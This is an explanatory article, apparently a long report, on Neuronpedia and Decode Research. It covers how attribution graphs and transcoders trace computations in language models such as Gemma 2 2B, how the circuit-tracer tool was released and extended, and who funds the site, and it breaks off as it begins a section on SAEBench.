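A laboratory that publishes through Neuronpedia doesn't have to build a website, run GPUs for outside users or spend years answering questions about either. Its work also appears beside its competitors' in the same format, to people who already know how to use the site. Decode can improve the pages after the laboratory has moved on to other work, as it did with Gemma Scope's labels.

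Competitors may also find it easier to publish together on a site that none of them owns. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues wrote a joint post on circuits research, with contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and EleutherAI among others, and Goodfire's website redirects readers to the copy on Neuronpedia. The site isn't fully independent of the laboratories, since Anthropic is one of its funders. But it does host work unfavorable to sparse autoencoders, its main subject, such as the AxBench release, titled *Steering LLMs? Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders*.

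Visitors can inspect only what the laboratories have chosen to publish, mostly for open-weight models. Google's autoencoders are for Gemma, not its commercial model, Gemini, and OpenAI's are for GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019. Neuronpedia also shows attribution graphs for one closed model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, but these come from Anthropic's own paper. Visitors can examine them but can't enter a new prompt, because only Anthropic can run the model with its internals exposed.

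Even with open weights, outsiders can't repeat the training of Gemma Scope and Qwen Scope or look up which passages shaped a latent, because the training text is private. The README advises contributors to build dashboards from the text that the model was trained on, but people without access to that text can't do this. The Qwen team also removed unusually large activations before training its autoencoders but didn't publish the cut-off, so anyone who tests the autoencoders on new text has to choose one.

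Results from an open model may also hold for a closed model from the same company, but outsiders cannot check this directly. A researcher can test the scam latent in Gemma 3 on thousands of emails and use it to steer the model, but still not know whether Gemini has anything similar.

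## How circuit tracing works and how it reached the site

A Neuronpedia page shows when a latent is active, and steering shows whether it can change the output, but neither shows how latents in different layers combine to produce an answer. For example, when Gemma 2 2B completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", its computation may include an intermediate step that represents Texas, or it may rely only on a learned association of "Dallas" and "capital" with "Austin". An attribution graph can help distinguish these possibilities because it shows which latents influenced which others, and the final output, on one prompt. Visitors have been able to generate their own graphs on the site since May 2025.

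### Transcoders

In each layer of a language model, attention copies information from earlier tokens to the current one, and an MLP block then processes each token separately. How the MLP processes one feature depends on which others are present. So if one autoencoder reads the activations before an MLP and another reads them after it, a latent in the first has no fixed effect on a latent in the second.

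A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing the MLP. It has the same equations as a sparse autoencoder, but it reads the MLP's input x and produces ŷ, a prediction of the MLP's output y. It therefore breaks down a step of the model's computation, rather than what the model represents at one point. Training again rewards accuracy and few active latents. A latent's encoder row shows which MLP inputs activate it, and its decoder column shows what it adds to the predicted output. The only nonlinear step between them is the latent's own activation function. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) prefer transcoders for this reason in *Circuit Tracing*, the Anthropic paper that introduced the current method.

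Like autoencoders, transcoders are sparse dictionaries, which describe activations as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. They also share some of the same faults. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and found no latent that was active on all twelve. Latents also became more specialised as the dictionary grew. The researchers note that the rest of the method would work with the model's own neurons in place of transcoders, although transcoders did substantially better in their tests.

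Most of the paper uses cross-layer transcoders, whose latents read from one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. A per-layer transcoder writes only to its own layer. For one prompt on an 18-layer research model, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps long with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. On a prompt about Copenhagen, the per-layer graph had a seven-step chain of Copenhagen latents, which the cross-layer graph reduced to latents in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the model does pass the information up step by step, the graph doesn't show those steps. Cross-layer transcoders also have many more parameters. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with two million latents for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on an H100, a data-centre GPU.

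### From a prompt to a graph

Transcoders alone are too inaccurate to explain a particular answer. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP in the 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts, which excluded easy ones where the model was more than 80% confident. So for each prompt, the method calculates the transcoder's error, y − ŷ, at every layer and token and adds it back as a constant. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The correction guarantees this match, so it isn't evidence that the transcoder works the same way as the MLP.

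The next obstacle is attention, where a latent's total influence isn't linear. A latent can affect both how much an attention head reads from each earlier token, called the head's attention pattern, and the information the head copies from those tokens. The method therefore records the attention patterns from the original run and holds them fixed, along with the factors that rescale the activations before each layer. A latent's score before its activation function is then the sum of the contributions from earlier parts of the graph.

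Each contribution is one edge of the graph, from a source s to a target t:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the effective weight between the two. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to a Gemma 3 model, describes how this weight breaks down for per-layer transcoders:

$$w_{s \to t} = d_s^{\top} J \, e_t$$

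The source's decoder column is $d_s$, and the target's encoder row is $e_t$. The matrix J describes how the signal changes as it travels from source to target through the fixed attention patterns and the residual stream.

Suppose a "Texas" latent at the token "Dallas" has an activation of 4 and a decoder column of (0.6, 0.8), and a "say Austin" latent at the last token has an encoder row of (1, 0.5). The dot product of the two vectors is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. If a single attention head connects the tokens with an attention weight of 0.5 and copies the information unchanged, the effective weight is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 and the edge is 4 × 0.5 = 2. If the "say Austin" latent also receives 1.5 from a "capital" latent, 0.3 from an error term and −0.2 from another latent, its score, ignoring its bias, is the sum of these inputs, 3.6.

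The graph's nodes are the input tokens, the active latents, the error terms and the most likely next tokens. Error nodes have edges going out but none coming in, so a path traced back to one ends there. One backward pass through the model, the same kind of calculation that training uses, gives all the edges into a node. The circuit-tracer library starts from the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if fewer cover 95% of the probability. It then works back through at most 7,500 latents by default. According to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which used the library with this limit, the remaining latents are unlikely to matter and larger graphs are hard to fit in memory.

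Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the software prunes the graph. It ignores the signs of the edges and divides each one by the total going into its target. In the example, the "Texas" latent provides 2 of a total of 4, or 50%. If the "say Austin" latent in turn provides 60% of the input to the word "Austin", the influence of "Texas" along this path is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. To include paths of every length, the software puts all these shares into a matrix A and adds up its powers:

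$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

By default, pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that carry about 98% of what remains. For one prompt about an acronym, this left Ameisen and colleagues with 55 nodes, whereas keeping 95% of the influence would have left 236. A finished graph may therefore omit many weak influences that matter together.

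### From "Dallas" to "Austin"

Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer* page presents a graph for the Dallas prompt, made with Google DeepMind's per-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B. The graph shows that both guesses about the model are partly right. Latents for Texas activate first and then promote latents for saying "Austin", but shortcuts also lead from "Dallas" to "Austin" without passing through Texas.

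Several latents in a new graph usually have similar roles, so users have to group them by hand under a label such as "Texas". They click on a node to see its feature page and strongest connections, then pin to a separate panel the nodes that seem important. According to PyPI's *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, a user groups nodes by holding down G and clicking on them, then types a name for the group.

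*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) links to an annotated version of the Dallas graph. Its "Texas" group contains six latents at the token "Dallas", between layers 4 and 20. A group for capital cities contains four latents, including the one labelled "cities" by Lin's newer labelling method. The graphs use labels from this method by default for the later layers.

Grouping takes judgement and a lot of time. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate it but found no method that covered all the groupings they needed. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, an attempt to improve on this with the same Dallas graph, cites an estimate that an experienced person needs about two hours per prompt.

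The finished groups are a hypothesis, which users can test by steering. In *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, Lin (2025) suppressed the "capital" group, and the model answered "Texas". When he suppressed the "Texas" group instead, it answered "Albany", the capital of New York. The model still named a capital, but for a different state, as expected if the two groups have separate functions. Adding a latent for California, which wasn't in the graph, changed the answer to "Sacramento". Lin called such results "pretty strong evidence" for the hypothesis, though not proof.

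Hanna and colleagues measured the same change. They multiplied the activations of the "Texas" latents by −4. They also took "California" latents they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland and added them at ten times their original strength. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%.

These interventions are very strong, and a large negative value does more than switch a latent off. Ameisen and colleagues also often needed negative multiples to change an answer, and suspect that their latents capture only part of each mechanism. They add that if the experiment uses the same fixed attention patterns as the graph, suppressing a latent is nearly certain to weaken the latents it feeds directly, so this result does little to confirm the graph. Effects further along are more informative, so the change from "Austin" to "Albany"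 is better evidence than a drop in the next latent would be.

They tested the graphs more systematically by switching off latents one at a time on 20 prompts. The graph's estimates of how much one latent influenced another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. They also disturbed the activations of the original model and its replacement in the same way. The two responded similarly one layer later, but the differences grew quickly over later layers, so short stretches of a graph are more trustworthy than long ones.

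### The release in May 2025

The basic idea was about a year old when Anthropic published its paper in March 2025. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda used transcoders to find paths through a model. Their algorithm started at the output, extended each path backwards one step at a time and kept only the strongest paths. It then merged them into a graph without counting shared parts twice. Anthropic's version added the cross-layer design, the error nodes and a way of pruning the whole graph at once.

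Anthropic also published the code for its graph display, but nobody outside the company could generate new graphs until there was a public version of the algorithm. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote one, circuit-tracer, in the Anthropic Fellows research programme, where Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic mentored them. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the release on 29 May. It credits Decode Research with the Neuronpedia interface, with Lin leading the work on the site and Tigges as science lead. The first public graphs also depended on transcoders for Gemma from Google DeepMind.

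The library can run Gemma 2 2B on the free GPUs in Google's Colab service. The transcoders are often much larger than the model, so the library keeps most of their weights on disk and loads them only when needed. On Neuronpedia, a user types a prompt and gets a graph with its own web address a few seconds later. Users can also upload graphs made with other software, and researchers at Goodfire and EleutherAI did so for two small models. By mid-June, Lin reported that almost 5,000 graphs had been generated on the site.

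### The August 2025 survey

Researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Goodfire, Google DeepMind and Decode published a joint survey of the method on Neuronpedia in August, when the total had passed 7,000. EleutherAI had written a separate library, and Goodfire had built its own version, described in *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*. Because these implementations were separate, a shared software error is less likely to explain the results. But Ameisen and Lindsey were among the survey's main contributors, so it wasn't an independent review of their work.

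The survey reports that the replications reproduced many of the original findings, including the Dallas graph, but with some missing pieces and some latents nobody could interpret. In Llama 3.2 1B, researchers found latents that track where clauses end. After the fragment "Because the suspect changed the file", these latents affect whether the model treats "the file" as the object of "changed" or as the subject of the next clause. Intervening on them changed how the model continued.

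Goodfire examined how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Some latents promoted larger numbers only when the first year ended in a number close to 11, while others promoted them regardless of the year. One promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with this task. The result looked rather different from Hanna and others' earlier account of the same behaviour, partly because so many latents responded to only a narrow range of years. The contributors admit that behaviours found in small models are often less exciting than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

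Four teams also compared eleven kinds of transcoder, partly by replacement score, the share of influence on the output that comes from the input tokens rather than from error nodes. Cross-layer transcoders generally scored best even with similar numbers of parameters, but per-layer ones weren't dramatically worse. In one experiment, the teams trained GPT-2's transcoders further to bring the model's predictions with the transcoders in place closer to its original predictions. The gap shrank by about 40%, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705, so matching the model's output more closely doesn't necessarily make the graph more complete.

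The survey names three limits that its contributors had found particularly important:

- **Error nodes:** In many graphs, so much influence comes from error nodes that the reader can't trace the important paths. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a disguised request for malware, which Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had led to the refusal.
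- **One prompt per graph:** A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers. To find a general method, researchers have to compare many graphs, and the survey leaves open how to merge them.
- **Lost geometry:** Other research suggests that models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs show lookup tables instead, such as a latent for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Training a transcoder preserves information but doesn't preserve its geometric arrangement.

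Lookup tables can still predict some effects of an intervention. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the latents for a final 6 in 36 + 59, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added the final digits 9 and 9. But when they suppressed the latents for a final 9, it answered 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 and 6. They advise against reading too much into the first result.

The survey refers readers to the original paper for other limits. One is that graphs show only active latents, so they can't explain an answer that depends on a latent staying off. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, latents for familiar people suppress latents for being unable to answer. To explain a confident false answer, a researcher has to notice that the suppressed latents are missing from the graph, usually by comparing two prompts. The original paper also lists unexplained attention as a limit, which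 the survey mentions only as a subject of recent extensions and future work.

### Newer models and attention

At first, users could generate graphs on the site only for Gemma 2 2B. Neuronpedia added Qwen3 4B in August 2025, with prompts limited to 64 tokens. That month, version 0.2.0 of circuit-tracer added support for cross-layer transcoders.

Version 0.3.0 of circuit-tracer, from January 2026, can replace TransformerLens with nnsight, a library for reading and changing the internals of models. Chanin and colleagues say this lets circuit-tracer work with any model in Hugging Face's Transformers library, as long as someone writes a short description of where the model's parts are. The user still needs a transcoder for every MLP, which is the harder requirement. Google DeepMind had just released transcoders for Gemma 3, so Neuronpedia could add graphs for that model.

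A correction followed six days later. According to Decode Research's release notes, the library had been making error nodes too large when it used skip transcoders, which have an extra direct connection from input to output. The mistake affected graphs for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3, making the transcoders appear to miss more than they did.

In February, circuit-tracer officially became part of Decode Research. A release that month let users trace back from any token or direction they chose, including the difference between two possible answers. Users can, for example, investigate why a model preferred "Austin" to "Dallas". Version 0.5.0, in April, added support for TopK transcoders.

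None of these versions explained attention. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". Haiku correctly predicts "Sally", and the graph links the prediction to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the question but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

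OpenMOSS, the Fudan University team, extended the method to cover this, and Neuronpedia added the team's graphs in April 2026. The graphs use Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), a sparse replacement for attention layers that He, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. Lorsa splits the mixed work of ordinary attention heads into units that people can interpret one at a time, much as a transcoder does for an MLP. The site shows these units as triangles and the transcoder latents as circles.

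Lin and colleagues explain that when a user selects a triangle, a panel lists the features that made the model attend from one token to another. Some of these work in pairs, with one feature at each token. On the Aunt Sally prompt, a useful list would connect the final "Aunt" with a feature at "Sally" that marks it as the word after "Aunt". The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of features, which is one reason Anthropic's original method left them out. At launch, Neuronpedia offered these graphs for only one model, Qwen3 1.7B.

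Another approach is to simplify the model's attention before tracing it. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes training GPT-2 further so that its attention heads read from fewer tokens. In one example, the signal between features passed through five heads, compared with more than forty in the original model. Across ten graphs of the retrained model, it took on average about a sixteenth as many connections between tokens to account for 90% of the influence. These graphs are much easier to follow, but they describe the retrained model, which may not work quite like the original GPT-2.

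## Who pays for the tools

Neuronpedia and SAELens are free to use, so nearly all their funding has come from donors. In 2023 donors made small grants to Lin and Bloom as individuals, and since then they have mostly supported Neuronpedia and Decode Research. Neither Neuronpedia nor Manifund gives amounts for some supporters, including Open Philanthropy and Anthropic.

### The first grants

In July 2023, Austin Chen gave Lin a $2,500 retroactive grant, a payment for work Lin had already done. The money came from Manifund's regranting programme, which gives selected people, called regrantors, a budget for projects they choose. Chen liked that Lin had built a working site before asking for money. In a comment on Manifund's *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, he estimated that three or four weeks of engineering at that standard would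 normally cost $10,000 to $20,000, so his grant covered at most a quarter of that cost.

Lin soon had a larger grant. Another regrantor, Joel Becker, congratulated him on one from "EV", and Lin replied that he now needed $25,000 less from Manifund. EV is almost certainly Effective Ventures, a charity that then hosted several funds connected with effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Lin later described the money as a three-month grant from an "EA fund", which is consistent with this. It may have come from the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for work on reducing risks from AI and other technologies, or from another of the charity's funds. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *May 2023 to March 2024*, name Effective Ventures as the Long-Term Future Fund's fiscal sponsor.

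Bloom's $25,000 from Manifund was a separate grant, made before he and Lin began working together.

Lin ran out of grant money in February 2024, just after applying to the Long-Term Future Fund and to Superalignment Fast Grants, a $10 million OpenAI programme for outside research on controlling very capable AI. Both gave him money. The Long-Term Future Fund supported the site for a year, and Manifund lists the OpenAI programme among Neuronpedia's later donors, without giving an amount.

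Lin asked the Long-Term Future Fund for $250,000 for Neuronpedia. In the fund's own accounts, Zhang and colleagues report that it paid out $5.36 million in 141 grants over the eleven months to the end of March 2024, or about $38,000 per grant. The full request would have equalled nearly 5% of that total, so Neuronpedia may well have received less.

### What a year costs

Lin's request in early 2024 included a budget. He dated the year "Feb 2023 to Feb 2024", presumably a slip for the following year. Most of his figures were monthly:

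| Item | Per month | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and databases | $3,000–5,000 | $36,000–60,000 |
| Contractors and other help | $3,000 | $36,000 |
| Lin's living costs | $5,000–7,000 | $60,000–84,000 |
| Taxes | | $90,000 |
| Total | | $222,000–270,000 |

The $250,000 Lin requested is near the middle of this range. Tax was the largest item, and he thought it might be even higher because he would be paid as a self-employed contractor. Servers made up about a fifth of the budget. Most of the rest was for one person to work full time, and Lin called the total close to the minimum for keeping the site running. With $500,000, he would have hired contractors to build several things at once.

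Server costs were low because the site ran a very small model, GPT-2 Small. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up about a quarter of a gigabyte, so Lin could run it on ordinary processors. He wanted to add GPT-2 XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, but that required a GPU with a lot of memory, and he warned that the cost rose very quickly.

Suppose a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory costs $2 an hour to rent. Running it all month, about 730 hours, so that visitors can use it at any time would cost $1,460. One GPU can hold a 27-billion-parameter model, but a 70-billion-parameter model needs two, at $2,920 a month. The larger model alone would use up nearly all of Lin's lower estimate for servers. Decode could save money by starting the model only on request, but visitors would have to wait while it loaded.

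Generating the dashboards is a separate, one-off cost. When Decode applied for a grant to produce 40 million Gemma Scope dashboards and their labels, it said it would spend all the money on computing. At EleutherAI's estimate of $1,300 to label 1.5 million latents, the labels alone would cost about $35,000.

The request gives no amount, although according to Manifund the parties had agreed on one in advance. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team and is a regrantor, had suggested the application and expected to fund at least part of it. His public list of donations doesn't include the grant, so it isn't clear who paid. Chen commented that the description was rather sparse and asked the team to publish the finished data and link to it. Lin replied that he had kept the description short because he wasn't sure what Google DeepMind would want revealed, and he added more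 detail.

### A project inside a charity

Decode receives donations through its fiscal sponsor, Ashgro. In a typical fiscal sponsorship, a funder gives the sponsor money for a specific project. The sponsor holds the money, makes sure the project spends it on charitable purposes, and pays the project's bills and often its staff. This lets a small team accept tax-deductible donations and large grants without having to set up a board, register a charity and file its accounts.

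Sponsors usually keep a percentage of each donation. A sponsor charging 5% would keep $6,650 of a $133,000 grant, far less than it would cost to employ someone to do the same administration. The project also gives up some control, since the sponsor is legally responsible for the money. If the sponsor got into trouble, projects with no problems of their own might have to wait for their funds or find a new sponsor.

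Ashgro provides this service to many AI safety projects. Zhang and colleagues describe two grants that the Long-Term Future Fund paid through it: $121,575 to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, and $99,330 to Alignment Ecosystem Development, which maintains websites for the field.

### How one funder arrived at $133,000

The largest amount on public record is $133,000. In its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, give this sum to Ashgro for the general support of Decode Research. The fund noted that some grants might fall through, but Manifund later named it among Neuronpedia's donors, so Tallinn most likely paid.

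Twelve people, called recommenders, assessed the applications that year. For each one, a recommender specified how much good additional money would do at each level of funding. Suppose a recommender thinks that the first $50,000 for project A would do 10 units of good per $1,000, and the next $50,000 only 4. For project B, the first $50,000 would do 6. The best use of $100,000 is then to give $50,000 to each project, even though A has the better start:

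$$(50 \times 10) + (50 \times 6) = 800 \qquad\qquad (50 \times 10) + (50 \times 4) = 700$$

Tallinn similarly specified how much he valued deferring to each recommender. Software then simulated many ways of dividing his money among the recommenders. They revised their figures as they talked, and Tallinn could make final changes. An organisation's total therefore depends on both its needs and what else the recommenders could fund.

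Of Decode's $133,000, $86,000 came from the main track, which had six recommenders, and $47,000 came from a simulated recommender that used the average of all twelve people's figures. Two smaller tracks, concerned with fairness and freedom, contributed nothing. The simulated recommender accounted for 35% of Decode's total but only 9% of the money recommended in the whole round. This may be because several people thought Decode moderately useful but none ranked it near the top, or because the main track had given it relatively little, so further funding still had a high value under the averaged figures. The announcement also lists a $20,000 speculation grant, which is an advance the fund can pay before a round ends. This grant appears to be part of the $133,000.

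At Lin's early-2024 rate of spending, $133,000 would last a little over six months. The early-2024 budget had paid for only one full-time person, but by the time of the dashboard request, Decode's team also included Bloom and Tigges.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders probably saw good uses for more money at Decode. The fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) estimates who would benefit if it had another $5 million or $10 million to give. One unnamed project, hosted by Ashgro, would get another $90,000 or $130,000. Its place in a roughly alphabetical list suggests that it is Decode. The larger sum would have almost doubled Decode's grant.

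The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) doesn't list Decode, although the total recommended had risen from $19 million to $34 million. The list covers most of the successful applications and doesn't name the unsuccessful ones, so it doesn't show whether Decode applied. In 2025 the fund also introduced matching pledges, which pay out only when other donors contribute. Applicants who accepted them got a boost in the rankings, but these pledges are harder to collect than an ordinary grant for a project with few other donors.

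### Later supporters and missing amounts

On its home page, Neuronpedia thanks Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), Anthropic, Manifund "and others". The page gives no dates or amounts for any of them. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025.

SAELens and other Decode projects received $6,800 through Neel Nanda's regranting, according to his Manifund profile, *Neel Nanda*. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* dates the grant to August 2025. Chanin requested it at Nanda's suggestion after Tigges left. Manifund quotes Nanda's reason, that Chanin's research knowledge would complement Lin's engineering.

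| Date | Funder | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Manifund | Lin, for the game | $2,500 |
| July 2023 | Manifund | Bloom, for research | $25,000 |
| 2023 | Probably Effective Ventures | Lin, for the game | $25,000 |
| 2024 | Long-Term Future Fund | Neuronpedia | Not stated |
| 2024 or later | OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | Neuronpedia | Not stated |
| 2024 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Decode Research | $133,000 |
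| August 2025 | Manifund | SAELens and other Decode projects | $6,800 |
| Not stated | Open Philanthropy, AISTOF, Anthropic | Neuronpedia | Not stated |

Apart from Bloom's grant, the stated amounts add up to $167,300. That is well below Lin's budget for a single year, and the site has been online for more than three years. Unless Lin has mostly worked without pay, most of the money must have come from the grants with no stated amount. Outsiders therefore can't tell which donor matters most, or how long the site could continue if that donor left.

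### How similar projects raise money

TransformerLens, the library SAELens usually uses to read activations, has depended partly on short grants. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund gave Bryce Meyer, who maintains the library, $50,000 for six months of work on open-source interpretability tools. In July and August 2025, three Manifund regrantors gave about $18,000 in total, including $13,000 from Nanda, as bridge funding until the next grant. At Meyer's 2023 rate, $18,000 pays for about two months of work. Grants like these can arrive quickly, but a maintainer who has to look for money every few months has less time for the code and is more likely to take a permanent job elsewhere.

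The National Deep Inference Fabric has more secure funding. It runs large open models and lets researchers read and change the activations remotely, which overlaps with part of what Neuronpedia does. David Bau of Northeastern University leads it, and the US National Science Foundation awarded the university $9 million for the project in 2024, 36 times Lin's annual budget. Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University Large Language Model Interpretability Research 2024* (2024) describes a private grant of $1,095,017 over two years for Bau's wider research. A public agency can fund equipment that no single research group would buy, and a university has staff to write and administer large applications. An application of that size would have been much harder for Lin, who was doing every job at Neuronpedia himself.

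Goodfire sells interpretability, so it can raise money from investors. Its *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* reports a $50 million investment round less than a year after the company's founding. Menlo Ventures led the round, and Anthropic took part. The money was for research and for Ember, a platform Goodfire was developing with customers. The $50 million would have paid for 200 years of Neuronpedia at Lin's early budget. But investors expect a return, so Goodfire has to keep some of what it makes for paying customers. It has released autoencoders publicly, including one that Neuronpedia hosts, but Goodfire can choose not to release future ones.

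In 2023 Lin said he was also open to selling investors a share in Neuronpedia, which was then still a game, but he doubted that an AI safety game would outperform the stock market.

Timaeus, a research group that studies how models develop during training, started with charitable grants as Neuronpedia did but grew far larger. Four Manifund regrantors gave it $143,000 in August 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended another $343,000 in 2024, paid through Ashgro. By the 2025 round, Timaeus had its own corporation to receive donations, and the fund recommended $276,000, including a $206,000 matching pledge. Timaeus later merged with another organisation, Resolution, and Manifund reports that this led to a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, the funder's largest ever for AI safety. Timaeus has its own research programme that a funder can expand, while Neuronpedia mostly supports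 other people's programmes.

### Why free tools are hard to fund

A laboratory that uses Neuronpedia gets the same pages whether or not it donates, so each user has a reason to let someone else pay. Decode's donation page lists one named donor, David Chanin, who maintains SAELens. Charging for access would bring in money but keep out the students and independent researchers the site helps most. Lin wanted hosting to be "free, open, and frictionless".

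Grantmakers have trouble judging shared tools because the benefits are spread over many people's work. Zhang and colleagues describe an internal disagreement about the $99,330 for Alignment Ecosystem Development. The fund manager who led the assessment strongly supported it, but two others who examined it weren't convinced it was good enough. Another manager, Oliver Habryka, had heard from many people who benefited, and thought good infrastructure often provides "illegible and diffuse support", meaning help that is hard to trace. The grant passed after a vote.

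The Long-Term Future Fund usually leans towards a grant when one manager is very excited and the others are neutral, because it expects such grants to produce more of the rare large successes. This favours bold research over a tool that many people find fairly useful. Lin seems to have understood this difficulty, and in his 2024 request he promised two technical notes, each with three case studies of how Neuronpedia had sped up research, so that funders could see specific results.

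The Long-Term Future Fund raised its standard for interpretability grants in early 2024, partly because other funders had become interested in the field. Zhang and colleagues call the change mild to moderate. The fund's overall standard had already risen and fallen with its finances, peaking around September 2023, so the same project could be accepted at one time and rejected at another.

Nanda gave $55,000 for one research project of four to six months to improve sparse autoencoders, about eight times what he gave SAELens and Decode in 2025. The difference may partly reflect how little the maintainers request, since Nanda paid the full amount Chanin asked for.

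### Dependence on a few donors and laboratories

Decode's supporters are less varied than they appear. During the period that Zhang and colleagues cover, Open Philanthropy matched other donations to the Long-Term Future Fund two to one, up to a limit. The fund said it was also distancing itself from Open Philanthropy to make both funders and grantees more independent. Tallinn's 2024 round included recommendations of $90,000 for Manifund and the $133,000 for Decode. If one of these large donors lost interest in interpretability, Decode could lose money from two sources at once.

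Funding from laboratories has its own risks. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, five months after it announced the Fast Grants. A website with monthly bills can't easily plan around changes like that. A laboratory that pays for the site may also have more say over what Lin builds next. Five of the nine releases that Neuronpedia features most prominently come from Anthropic or its Fellows programme, and two from Google DeepMind. These laboratories produce much of the field's best-known work, so the choice is easy to explain without financial influence. But Neuronpedia doesn't publish what Anthropic has paid or on what terms, so outsiders can't rule that influence out.

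Nanda supervised Bloom at MATS, his team at Google DeepMind publishes on Neuronpedia, and he controls a budget that Decode can request money from. He knows the tools, which makes him a good judge of them, and he quickly noticed that Decode had lost its main researcher. These overlapping roles also mean that one person's opinion affects the mentoring, the largest releases and part of the funding.

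Money from the laboratories may soon become much more important. Manifund says people in the field expect a lot of money from Anthropic and OpenAI to flow into AI safety. This could end the funding shortage for projects like Decode, but more of the donors would then have ties to the companies whose models the tools are meant to examine.

### Did the small early grants work?

Manifund counts the grants to Lin and Bloom among its best, and Chen has called the Neuronpedia grant "one of my most prescient grants". Manifund argues that individuals with specialist knowledge notice good projects early and can fund them quickly, and that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. The typical grant is between $5,000 and $50,000 (Manifund, 2025). Lin and Bloom together received $27,500, about 0.5% of the $5.1 million the programme has given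 out. Researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic now use the tools the two developed.

The evidence that the grant made a difference is stronger for Bloom than for Lin. Lin built the site before Chen paid him, and soon afterwards he had a grant from EV that was ten times as large. He would probably have continued without the $2,500, though the early encouragement may have mattered more than the money. Bloom's $25,000 paid for half a year of work. He reported to his funders on Manifund that he had switched to sparse autoencoders and built his own library for training them, which became SAELens. Manifund also credits the grant with his work on Gemma Scope, but this is doubtful because the suite came out a year after the grant, when Bloom and Lin had other funding.

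Neither man finished the project his grant originally supported. Lin closed the game, and Bloom changed his research topic. A funder who had insisted on the original plans might have gotten a more popular game about neurons but no SAELens. This supports funding capable people and letting them change direction, which is easier with a grant of $25,000 than with one of $1 million.

However, Manifund chose its examples from 331 grants after seeing how they turned out, so they don't show how the average grant did. Its calculation for Timaeus is also generous. Manifund treats the original $143,000 as if it had bought a stake in the organisation, one that has since grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the programme's entire budget to date. But a later donor's willingness to pay is only indirect evidence that the research is valuable, and the $160 million was for a merged organisation.

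Other small grants helped the same group of people. Nanda gave $4,000 in computing funds to a project led by Tom McGrath, a former DeepMind researcher, with Bloom collaborating. According to its Manifund proposal, the project aimed to find good settings for sparse autoencoders and train an open set of them for GPT-2 Small, then for larger models. McGrath later co-founded Goodfire, which raised $50 million from investors, while Decode still depends on donations.

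## What tests of sparse autoencoders have found

Donors supported Neuronpedia and SAELens in the hope that sparse autoencoders would help people understand AI models. By early 2025 researchers had published thousands of autoencoders, but there was little evidence that they performed any practical task better than simpler methods. Several groups then tested this, and Decode's staff helped with one of the largest tests.

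### SAEBench

Researchers usually compared new designs by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of active latents. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, argue that this can mislead, and give an extreme example. An autoencoder with unlimited latents could have a separate one for every activation vector the model ever produces. It would reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent per token, and explain nothing. They therefore scored autoencoders on eight tests:

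| Test | What a good autoencoder does |
|---|---|
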